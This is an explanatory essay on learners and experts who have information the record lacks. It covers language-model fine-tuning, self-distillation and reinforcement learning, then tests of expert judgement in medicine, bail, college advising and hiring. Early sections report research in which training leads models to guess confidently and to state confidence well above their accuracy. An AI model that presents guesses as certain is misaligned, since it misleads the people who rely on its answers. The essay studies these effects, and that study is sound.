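The researchers then took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original answers, it had answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

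The experiment shows that learning unknown facts can do harm, at least in one model answering short questions, but not that the model learned a habit of guessing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model had already learned about others, and such forgetting would also lower accuracy. Using "I don't know" labels doesn't show which explanation is right, because the labels remove both the new facts and the unsupported answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence for another cause, that newly learned names become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

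Work by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, supports Schulman's explanation more directly. When a fine-tuned model was asked a question it couldn't answer, its response resembled the answers to unknown questions in its fine-tuning data.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation deliberately gives the teacher more information than the student. In the version for mathematics that Robert and Qader (2026) describe in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a language model attempts a problem as the student. The same model, as the teacher, then reads the attempt with a reference solution added to its prompt. At each point in the attempt, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides detailed feedback without a larger model. Robert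 and Qader count more than 200 works in the field.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that, with one common training objective, the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions the teacher might have seen. Some mismatch remains whenever the teacher's next token depends on a solution the student can't infer.

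They also measured how much the teacher's information helps by cutting off the student's failed attempts partway through and having a small model continue them. The model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. Training only on successful attempts, where the teacher has little advantage, improved average test scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. The standard method's gain shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest.

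A student can learn nothing even from a perfect teacher, as *PAST* (2026) proves with a simple task. The student writes a row of zeros and ones and succeeds if they are all the same. At first, it chooses each digit by a coin toss. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. Following these recommendations would always succeed, but the student can't predict its own last toss. The recommendations therefore average out to a coin toss, and the student learns nothing. With ten digits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. It could have succeeded every time by repeating its first digit, which requires no hidden information.

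Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that students can also lose their expressions of doubt. They counted ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in a model's answers to 100 hard maths problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer without help, and 8.8 when its prompt contained a full solution, including the reasoning.

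They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either without help or with access to the solution. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. Training on answers written without help lowered this to 51.0%, and training on answers written with the solution lowered it to 20.2%. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also reduced the use of words expressing doubt, and scores on the same competition fell by about 40%.

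This is compatible with the averaging result, which implies that an average of several teachers should be less certain than any one of them. The student can assign probability to several possible next steps and still write each one in confident language. If the teacher almost never writes "wait", whichever solution it is shown, then "wait" is also rare in the average.

Losing doubt isn't always harmful. In chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters more on unfamiliar problems, because it helps the model find and correct mistakes.

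It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from hidden information. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that a worked solution gives the teacher a style to copy as well as facts. In Kim and colleagues' test, a solution without its reasoning raised the model's score from 0.30 to 0.78, but the model still used 159.8 doubt words per answer. Most of the doubt went away only when the model saw the full reasoning.

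Training a model to stop expressing doubt may do harm even when no information is hidden from it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by much of the same team, fine-tuned each of two models on correct answers it had produced when asked not to express doubt. One model's accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other's from 16.7% to 3.3%. These figures would fit a 30-question test, on which the drops would be only two and four questions. Robert and Qader warn that scores on such small tests can vary by up to 15 points by chance.

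Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured stated confidence directly. They asked models to end each answer with a probability that it was right. One method showed the teacher an expert's demonstration, and the other gave it feedback on attempts. These are the results for one model on science questions:

| Training | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
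| None | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Teacher with a demonstration | 97.2% | 49.1% |
| Teacher with feedback | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| Demonstration, with corrected confidence | 38.2% | 50.0% |
| Feedback, with corrected confidence | 77.0% | 80.3% |

The researchers blame the informed teachers for severe overconfidence. Training raised stated confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so both trained versions were less overconfident than the original model. The table therefore doesn't show that informed teachers created the problem. The correction replaces the student's stated confidence with the share of its own attempts that were right. This brought confidence much closer to accuracy without making the answers worse, though the model trained on demonstrations became underconfident.

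### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

One objection is that these problems disappear once a model learns by reinforcement from its own outputs. A model that opens boxes for a reward will find a frog half the time. Schulman and Goldberg both recommend reinforcement learning for a similar reason: made-up answers are usually wrong, so they should earn low scores.

The padlock experiment supports the objection, but training on a model's own outputs isn't enough by itself. On-policy self-distillation also does this, yet Kim and colleagues found that students expressed less doubt afterward, because the feedback came from a teacher that had seen the solution. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scored the same model's attempts by their final answers. GRPO slightly increased doubt words and raised the competition score from 54.7% to 56.0%. In another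 model, it reduced doubt words, but less than self-distillation did. Adding a penalty for doubt words to GRPO lowered performance, which suggests that losing those words caused part of the damage.

The scoring rule matters as well. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala argues that training encourages confident guessing if it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn p − c(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only if

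p > c / (1 + c)

If c is zero, the model should always guess, however small its chance of being right, whereas if c is 1, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to guess even when the model predicts its own chance of success perfectly. Goldberg notes that teaching a model to say "I don't know" is also hard in practice, because a model that never says it can't earn a reward for saying it.

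The people who score answers may not know the facts either. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that human ratings tend to reward answers that sound right, and that OpenAI's method at the time learned which of two answers people preferred but not how much better it was.

A commenter on Goldberg's essay cited OpenAI's InstructGPT study as evidence against its argument. In that study, models fine-tuned on written answers made up facts less often than both the original models and models trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Another commenter replied that the difference from the reinforcement learning models held only for the largest model. Even so, that result is a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs always reduces made-up answers.

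## Testing whether experts use information outside the record

In an invented example, we can stipulate that the expert knows something the learner doesn't, but with real data we have to show it. A doctor who treats two patients with the same chart differently may have noticed something about one of them, or she may just be inconsistent. We can't tell which from her decisions alone. But if she noticed something that mattered, then among patients with the same chart, her decisions will be related to their outcomes.

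### Why accuracy doesn't answer the question

Let Ŷ be the expert's prediction of the outcome Y. If the expert adds nothing to the record X, then

H₀: Y is independent of Ŷ given X

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of the hypothesis (H₀) that an expert's prediction doesn't help predict the outcome Y once the recorded information X is known. If H₀ is false, the expert's predictions contain information about Y that no algorithm can extract from X. When the expert's decision can't affect the outcome, H₀ is the same condition as unconfoundedness.

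It may seem simpler to check whether the expert is more accurate than an algorithm, but an expert can have outside information and still predict badly. In an example by Alur and colleagues, the outcome is

Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm sees only X. The expert sees X and U but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive or negative:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. In the simulation, X is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, and both kinds of noise follow a standard bell curve. The algorithm predicts X, which is the best it can do, and has an average squared error of 1.33. The expert's error is 2.67, and even the best linear rescaling of her predictions only lowers it to 1.92.

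Suppose another expert ignores U and predicts sign(X) plus noise. Her average squared error is also 2.67, because sign(U) is as far from U, on average, as zero is. The two experts are equally accurate, but only the first can add information to the algorithm.

### Swapping the predictions

The test, which Alur and colleagues call ExpertTest, has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical X, starting with the closest.
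2. Compute the error of the expert's predictions for these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Then compute the error again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and count how often the error is lower than it was with the real predictions, breaking ties at random.

If the expert used only X, each prediction could just as easily have belonged to the other case in its pair, so swapping the predictions would not systematically change the error. If almost every round of swaps increases the error, the expert could tell apart cases that look the same in the record. The share counted in step 4 is roughly the p-value, the probability that an expert without outside information would do this well by luck.

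In the simulated example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the outside information in 94% of datasets. When the researchers matched the cases on U as well as X, so that nothing was hidden, the test gave a false positive in 3% of datasets.

False alarms become a problem when the pairs don't match well. If one patient's chart looks slightly worse than the other's, a doctor who reads charts carefully will tend to admit the right patient, and a swap will increase the error even though she used only the chart. For a significance level α, L pairs and K rounds of swaps, the probability of a false alarm is at most

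α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1)

where ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss. For identical pairs, ε is zero. But with 100 pairs, an ε of only 0.001 can add more than nine percentage points to the false alarm rate. In one simulation, the expert had no outside information and there were three recorded variables. When the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test raised a false alarm every time.

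Using only the closest pairs reduces this risk but makes real expertise harder to detect. In another simulation, where X was useless for predicting the outcome, a test with 25 pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an expert only if she was right in about three-quarters of them. With 150 pairs, she had to be right in about 60%.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23, adds up points for warning signs such as low blood pressure, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home.

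The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Admitted, among those with a bad outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
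| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The score with a threshold of 7 is far more accurate than the doctors. But using it would have meant sending home 27% of the patients with a bad outcome, or about 400 people, while the doctors sent home about 1%. In the accuracy calculation, an unnecessary night in hospital counts as much as a missed bleed.

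The test itself avoids this problem. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair can change the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. This was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome, so a swap increased the number of errors. In the other two, a swap reduced it. In 44 flips, a fair coin would produce a result this lopsided less than once in ten billion attempts. The published p-value is "below 0.001" only because the researchers used 1,000 rounds of swaps. The relative severity of the two kinds of error doesn't matter either, because each of these swaps adds or removes one of each kind.

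So the doctors were using something besides the score's inputs. However, X included only nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. It didn't include the patient's age or medicines. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may or may not appear in a patient's electronic record. The 42 pairs don't show that the doctors used a cue missing from the hospital's records, because an algorithm with the full chart might have found some or all of what they used.

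The score also sorts laboratory results and vital signs into ranges, so two patients with identical inputs to the score can have different blood pressures. When the researchers matched patients on the exact measurements, 36 swaps increased the error and 6 reduced it. None of these pairs matched perfectly, so this version of the test protects less against false alarms.

Admission may also affect the recorded outcome, though the test assumes it doesn't. Doctors might perform a procedure on an admitted patient whose bleeding would have stopped at home. A patient who went home, got worse and went to a hospital outside the system would count as having no bad outcome. Both would make the doctors' decisions look better informed than they were. The researchers argue that the problem is limited, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure and the health system is the dominant one in its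 region. Their argument is reasonable, but we can't tell how many of the 42 pairs these effects explain.

Even if the doctors did have outside information, it doesn't follow that they should overrule the score, because they may use that information badly.

### Finding the patients for whom judgement helps

ExpertTest gives a single result for all patients, but a hospital would want to know which patients need a doctor's opinion. It could look separately at each group of patients with identical inputs, but 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 such groups, most of which contained only a handful of people.

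*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, by much of the same team, uses larger groups. The researchers first choose a family of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients S is indistinguishable to that family if, for every algorithm f in it,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for some small α. Within such a group, no algorithm's predictions are more than weakly related to the outcome. The patients' charts don't have to be similar, as long as the algorithms can't use the differences to predict who will do badly. If the doctors' decisions are still related to the outcome within the group, they add something that the whole family lacks. A simple prediction from those decisions then has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the family, by at least

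4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

where the covariance is the one within the group.

For the bleeding patients, the family consisted of decision trees with at most three successive splits on the nine inputs and the score. This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still carried information within groups, particularly in one. But across all these patients, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which could be due to chance.

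For each group, a hospital could admit everybody, send everybody home or leave the decision to the doctors, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy consults doctors only for the group where they add the most, and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients who turn out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. But it admits only 97.4% of those with a bad outcome, below the guideline minimum of 99%. A safer policy automatically admits the 7.6% of patients at highest risk, all of whom the doctors admitted anyway. The researchers compared all the policies on the same 724 patients, so the most attractive ones would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

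This method can't establish that the doctors' extra information is missing from the record, because the chosen algorithms may be too simple to find it there. For example, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), three radiologists and eight algorithms examined the same 500 chest X-rays for partly or fully collapsed lungs and did about equally well overall. All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 X-rays. Among the patients in this group who didn't have one, the radiologists correctly said so in 19%, 43% and 48% of cases, but they also missed 7%, 16% and 27% of the real collapses. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so whatever they added was in the record. The "correct" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent skill may reflect habits that radiologists share.

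Experts can agree with each other and still often be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a web page to different visitors. They agreed with each other well above chance (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they were right only 48.5% of the time. A majority vote was right in 24 of 50 tests.

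Alur and colleagues also used a task without this problem. People looked at photographs of teams that had already attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded, so their guesses couldn't affect the outcome. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet the people's guesses carried information about which teams had escaped within every group of photographs that a family of small decision trees couldn't distinguish. People saw more than the algorithm did, but a more complex algorithm might still have found the same information in the 33 features.

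*ComplLLM* (2026) approaches the problem from the other direction, by fine-tuning a language model to find information that would complement an existing decision-maker's judgement.

### When the expert's action changes the outcome

A guess about an escape room has no effect on the result, but a college adviser who recommends tutoring is trying to change a student's grades. Suppose she chooses students for tutoring by tossing a coin, and tutoring works. Among students with the same record, those she chose will get better grades. Swapping her choices between these students will increase the error, so ExpertTest will wrongly indicate that she used outside information.

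The opposite can also happen. Students who get help because they are in trouble may do worse than other students even if the help benefits them, like the ventilated patients in the hospital with a thousand identical charts.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, define what it would mean for an adviser to use outside information well. An action is "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

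- It improves the student's chances.
- The adviser is more likely to take it because of a hidden fact U about the student.
- It helps the student more than it would if U were different.

They prove that data on X, the action and the outcome can't establish this without further assumptions, however many students there are. Their proof constructs two situations that produce the same record. In a numerical version, two universities have 800 students each, all with the same X.

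At the first university, half the students have a problem that only comes up in conversation. The adviser helps all 400 of them, and they all succeed. She also helps 200 of the other students, and 100 of those succeed. At the second university, there is no hidden problem. The adviser picks 600 students at random and helps them, and 500 succeed. At both universities, every student who gets no help fails.

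The first adviser's help for the 400 students is expertly targeted, while none of the second adviser's help is. But both records show 600 students who received help, 500 of whom succeeded, and 200 who received none and failed, so ExpertTest would give the same result for both advisers.

The test is still useful for screening. Schechtman and colleagues prove that if actions and outcomes are related among students with the same X, then the action changes some student's outcome, the adviser uses outside information, or both. Expert targeting always produces such a relationship unless the effects of the action and the hidden fact exactly cancel out, which is unlikely. Tests for hidden confounders in treatment effects need additional data or assumptions to go further.

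### College advising at Georgia State University

Schechtman and colleagues used this screening test on data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, which gave 520 students intensive advising and 517 ordinary advising. The intensive programme combined frequent meetings with software that flagged at-risk students, and it raised the graduation rate. Its advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used in each. The trial assigned students to the programme at random, but the advisers chose the interventions, so the randomisation doesn't solve the problem of the two universities.

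After removing incomplete data and summer terms, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They matched students on the semester and on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades, test scores and family finances. They then tested each intervention in both directions, since help for struggling students might go with worse results. Five kinds passed:

| Intervention | Outcome in students who received it | Corrected p-value |
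|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | More likely to have high grades | 0.040 |
| Ask the student to make an appointment | Less likely to have high grades | 0.040 |
| Correct the class schedule | Less likely to have high grades | 0.050 |
| Discuss problems with progress | Less likely to have high grades | 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | More likely to enrol the next term | 0.040 |

These five kinds make up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the researchers estimate that two in three were plausibly targeted with outside information. That figure counts every intervention of a kind that passed the test, including all the schedule recommendations, which advisers gave to most students by default.

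The statistical evidence is also weak. All five p-values are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, and in another version of the test, the p-value for schedule corrections was 0.059, just above it. The researchers couldn't match students exactly, which makes false positives more likely. They found no significant relationship between first-year interventions and graduation or enrolment after four years.

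As in the bleeding study, X included only part of the record. The matching left out students' grades from earlier college terms, although the university had them. An adviser could therefore pass the test by telling students to change their schedules after a bad term, without learning anything from talking with them.

The advisers' notes are more convincing. The researchers read 1,594 comments, which describe many things that enrolment data probably wouldn't contain. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another had no permanent home and was staying with friends and family. Advisers also responded differently to similar requests. When a student felt uncomfortable in a mathematics course and planned to take it in the summer, the adviser agreed that the student should withdraw. When another just wanted a break from mathematics, the adviser pushed the student,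 who needed the credits, to take the class.

But the notes also suggest more ordinary explanations for some of the results. Advisers gave 166 reasons for asking a student to make an appointment. Of these, 109 were about low engagement, usually that the student had missed an appointment or never made one, and another 12 were that the student hadn't registered for classes. A university's booking and enrolment systems could record all of this. Students also often asked for advice about next term's schedule, and a student who asks is probably planning to come back. This could explain why schedule recommendations were associated with continued enrolment, even if the advice made no difference.

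The notes are therefore good evidence that advisers used outside information, but much weaker evidence that it improved students' results. Schechtman and colleagues recommend controlled experiments to test whether it did. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) identifies a possible drawback of such experiments. It proves that when nobody can observe what the alternative decision would have led to, a test can identify the better of two decision-makers, but only by making some decisions worse.

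## Whether unrecorded cues make human decisions better

Experts such as the Georgia State advisers know things that the record leaves out, but people disagree about whether this knowledge improves their decisions. Some see it as the main reason to let experts overrule an algorithm. Others think it mostly makes decisions worse, because experts react to facts that don't predict the outcome, give too much weight to facts that do, or act on prejudice.

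### Clinicians and formulas

The oldest evidence favours formulas over human judgment. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always predicted as well as people or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in most studies the advantage was small or absent.

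Studies comparing human judgment with formulas are weaker evidence about hidden cues than they seem because, like Meehl's original comparison, they give both sides the same data. Those data can include an interviewer's impressions, which a formula can use once they are recorded as ratings. To find out whether unwritten impressions help, researchers need to compare a formula with people who know more than it does, and check both against actual outcomes.

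### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Bail is a good setting for studying whether unrecorded cues improve decisions, but its records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge jails 20 who strike her as dangerous and releases the other 80 until their trials. Of those 80, eight miss a court date or get arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. The recorded misconduct rate is 10%. If the judge had released everybody, the rate could have been anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 misbehaved, to 28%, if all of them did.

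Data like these have selective labels, meaning that the outcome (the label) is seen only for cases that an earlier decision let through. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on them estimates

P(misconduct | x, released)

when its users want to know P(misconduct | x, do(release)). If the judge is good at spotting danger, the model learns from the people she trusted and is too optimistic about the people she didn't. If her impressions are worse than useless, the error goes the other way.

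Outcomes after release can be missing from the data even when the judge sees nothing beyond the file. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no such outcomes for that group, and reweighting the other cases can't supply them.

### Lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. Judges who work at the same place and time therefore see similar mixes of defendants, even in traits the files leave out. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows how they behave. Suppose a second judge gets 100 defendants with the same file as before and releases 95, of whom 14 misbehave. The rate for all 100 must lie between 14% and 19%, a much narrower range than the earlier 8% to 28%.

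*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) considers a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody, so that the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the rate for all defendants. Few courts have such a judge, so the paper plots each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fits a line or curve, and extends it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the rate for all defendants.

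A study of 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges measured racial disparities in an algorithm's recommendations. At the city's average release rate, the algorithm would have released white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels biased this measure only slightly.

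The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. It also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release, which is doubtful if some judges also order supervision or treatment that reduces misconduct.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who see more than the record contains. It obtains only partial answers about how well algorithms could do, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. To get a single answer, it assumes that no hidden cue matters (unconfoundedness) and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

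### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York judges with a machine-learning algorithm that predicts what defendants will do if released. In one simulation, using the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

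These gains could be an illusion if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the data. The researchers therefore used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. We can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Both groups were released, so their behaviour is on record and we don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

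The strict judge can use everything she sees in court, so the comparison tests whether her extra information improves her decisions. But the lenient judge has already removed the ten people who worried her most, perhaps because of something only she could see. The comparison therefore shows that an algorithm can choose the next ten well, but it is weaker evidence of how well an algorithm would decide every case alone.

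Judges might also care about more than the total number of crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

Ashesh Rambachan's estimate for New York is more cautious. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, given their characteristics, and the true share could be much larger.

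### Judges who overrule a score

A judge who sees an algorithm's prediction could follow it in most cases and overrule it only when she knows better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges do this, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and recommended jail for those who scored 6. Judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of its recommendations to release.

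For judge j, who releases a share r of her defendants, the researchers calculated

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − M(r)

where Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people she released. M(r) is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. Comparing the two at the same release rate prevents a judge from looking worse just because she prefers to jail fewer people.

The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, and how those people would have behaved if released was never observed. The researchers therefore estimated M(r) by extending lines across judges, as in the New York work on discrimination. Without the near-random assignment of cases to judges, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges being worse than the algorithm.

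The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it (standard error 6 percentage points), and 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 points (standard error 0.5). A more sophisticated algorithm did better than 95% of the judges.

They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. This result is weaker. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13.2 of those misbehaved. The extended line implies that 14.7 of the 100 would have misbehaved if judges had released everybody. So only about 1.5 of the 17 people in jail would have misbehaved, which is 9%, compared with 15.9% of those released. But the figure of 14.7 has a standard error of 1.0, large enough to erase most of that difference.

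Luck doesn't explain all of the variation between judges. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to compare two periods, a judge predicted from the first period to be one point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

### What the better judges knew

The researchers then divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained the rest. Some judges in the stronger group therefore probably did worse than the algorithm too, but the group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The weaker group's rate was 3.5 points above it.

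The stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and responded in similar ways to the facts it used. A model that imitated the stronger judges using only those facts would have had nearly the same misconduct rate as one that imitated the weaker judges. But the actual stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Something outside the algorithm's inputs seems to have helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

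Most of that information was written down, however. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a report that included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any concerns raised by a pretrial services officer. Much of the report was not an input to the algorithm, but a better algorithm could read it. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions, so these judges had little opportunity to notice the kind of unrecorded cue a doctor sees at the bedside.

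Angelova and colleagues added variables to their models of the judges' decisions for the parts of the report that the algorithm doesn't use. Predictable use of the algorithm's inputs accounted for 0.7 of the weaker group's 3.5 points, and adding the rest of the report raised that only to 1.0. The added variables explained almost none of the stronger group's advantage. The study therefore gives good evidence that some judges use outside information better than others, but it doesn't identify what the best judges know.

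The stronger judges may also have changed how defendants behaved. They were 12.8 points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these measures prevent misconduct, the judges who use them more often will have better results even if they are no better at recognising who is dangerous. The analysis treats each defendant's potential for misconduct as fixed, so it can't separate the two explanations.

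Judges may also seem to do worse than the algorithm because they have different aims, although the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct when setting bail. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. These checks would not detect a judge who releases a mother of three for the sake of her children.

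An override isn't always a sign that the judge knows something the algorithm doesn't, because judges may also follow or ignore a recommendation based on how the decision will look. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as evidence that recommendations change what judges risk by making certain decisions. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

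### Managers, doctors and hotline workers

Hiring managers meet applicants, so they have more chance to pick up unwritten cues. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job with high turnover. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could still hire anyone, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired.

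In data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more should have ended up with better workers. The researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers, though they had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires.

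The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant turned down an offer appears to have overruled the test. If good applicants turn down jobs at workplaces that workers also leave quickly, the managers there will look worse than they are. Hoffman and colleagues try to limit this problem. Their result is also an average, so some individual exceptions may have been well informed.

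Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Some doctors may still have had good reasons that nobody recorded, which the study could not detect. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

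A radiology experiment gives some support to the view that context improves human decisions. In Agarwal and colleagues (2023), as Angelova and colleagues summarise it, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more likely on average to reach the right decision only when the radiologists also received contextual information, such as the patient's history. But hospitals record patients' histories, so the result is a reason to provide the history to whoever reads the scan, whether a person or a program. It doesn't show whether radiologists benefit from information that only they can see.

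Child abuse hotlines are closer to a truly hidden cue, since the worker hears the caller and the risk model does not. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova analysed data on 83,311 referrals in Allegheny County, with more than 800 variables for each. The data showed whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, but only for referrals that a worker had sent for investigation.

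The researchers tried to fill the gap with the workers' own judgement, by assuming that no removal would have occurred in the kinds of cases workers almost never investigated. This made little difference to the model's performance, because few rejections were that predictable. The model trained on removals also tended to predict a low risk for the cases that workers confidently rejected.

This agreement is mildly reassuring about the workers, but it doesn't show that listening to the caller helps. The method learns from workers only when they treat cases with similar records alike. If a frightened voice makes a worker investigate one case and not another with the same record, the method excludes both. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that a model of removals misses some high-risk cases, but no recorded outcome confirms that workers are right about them.

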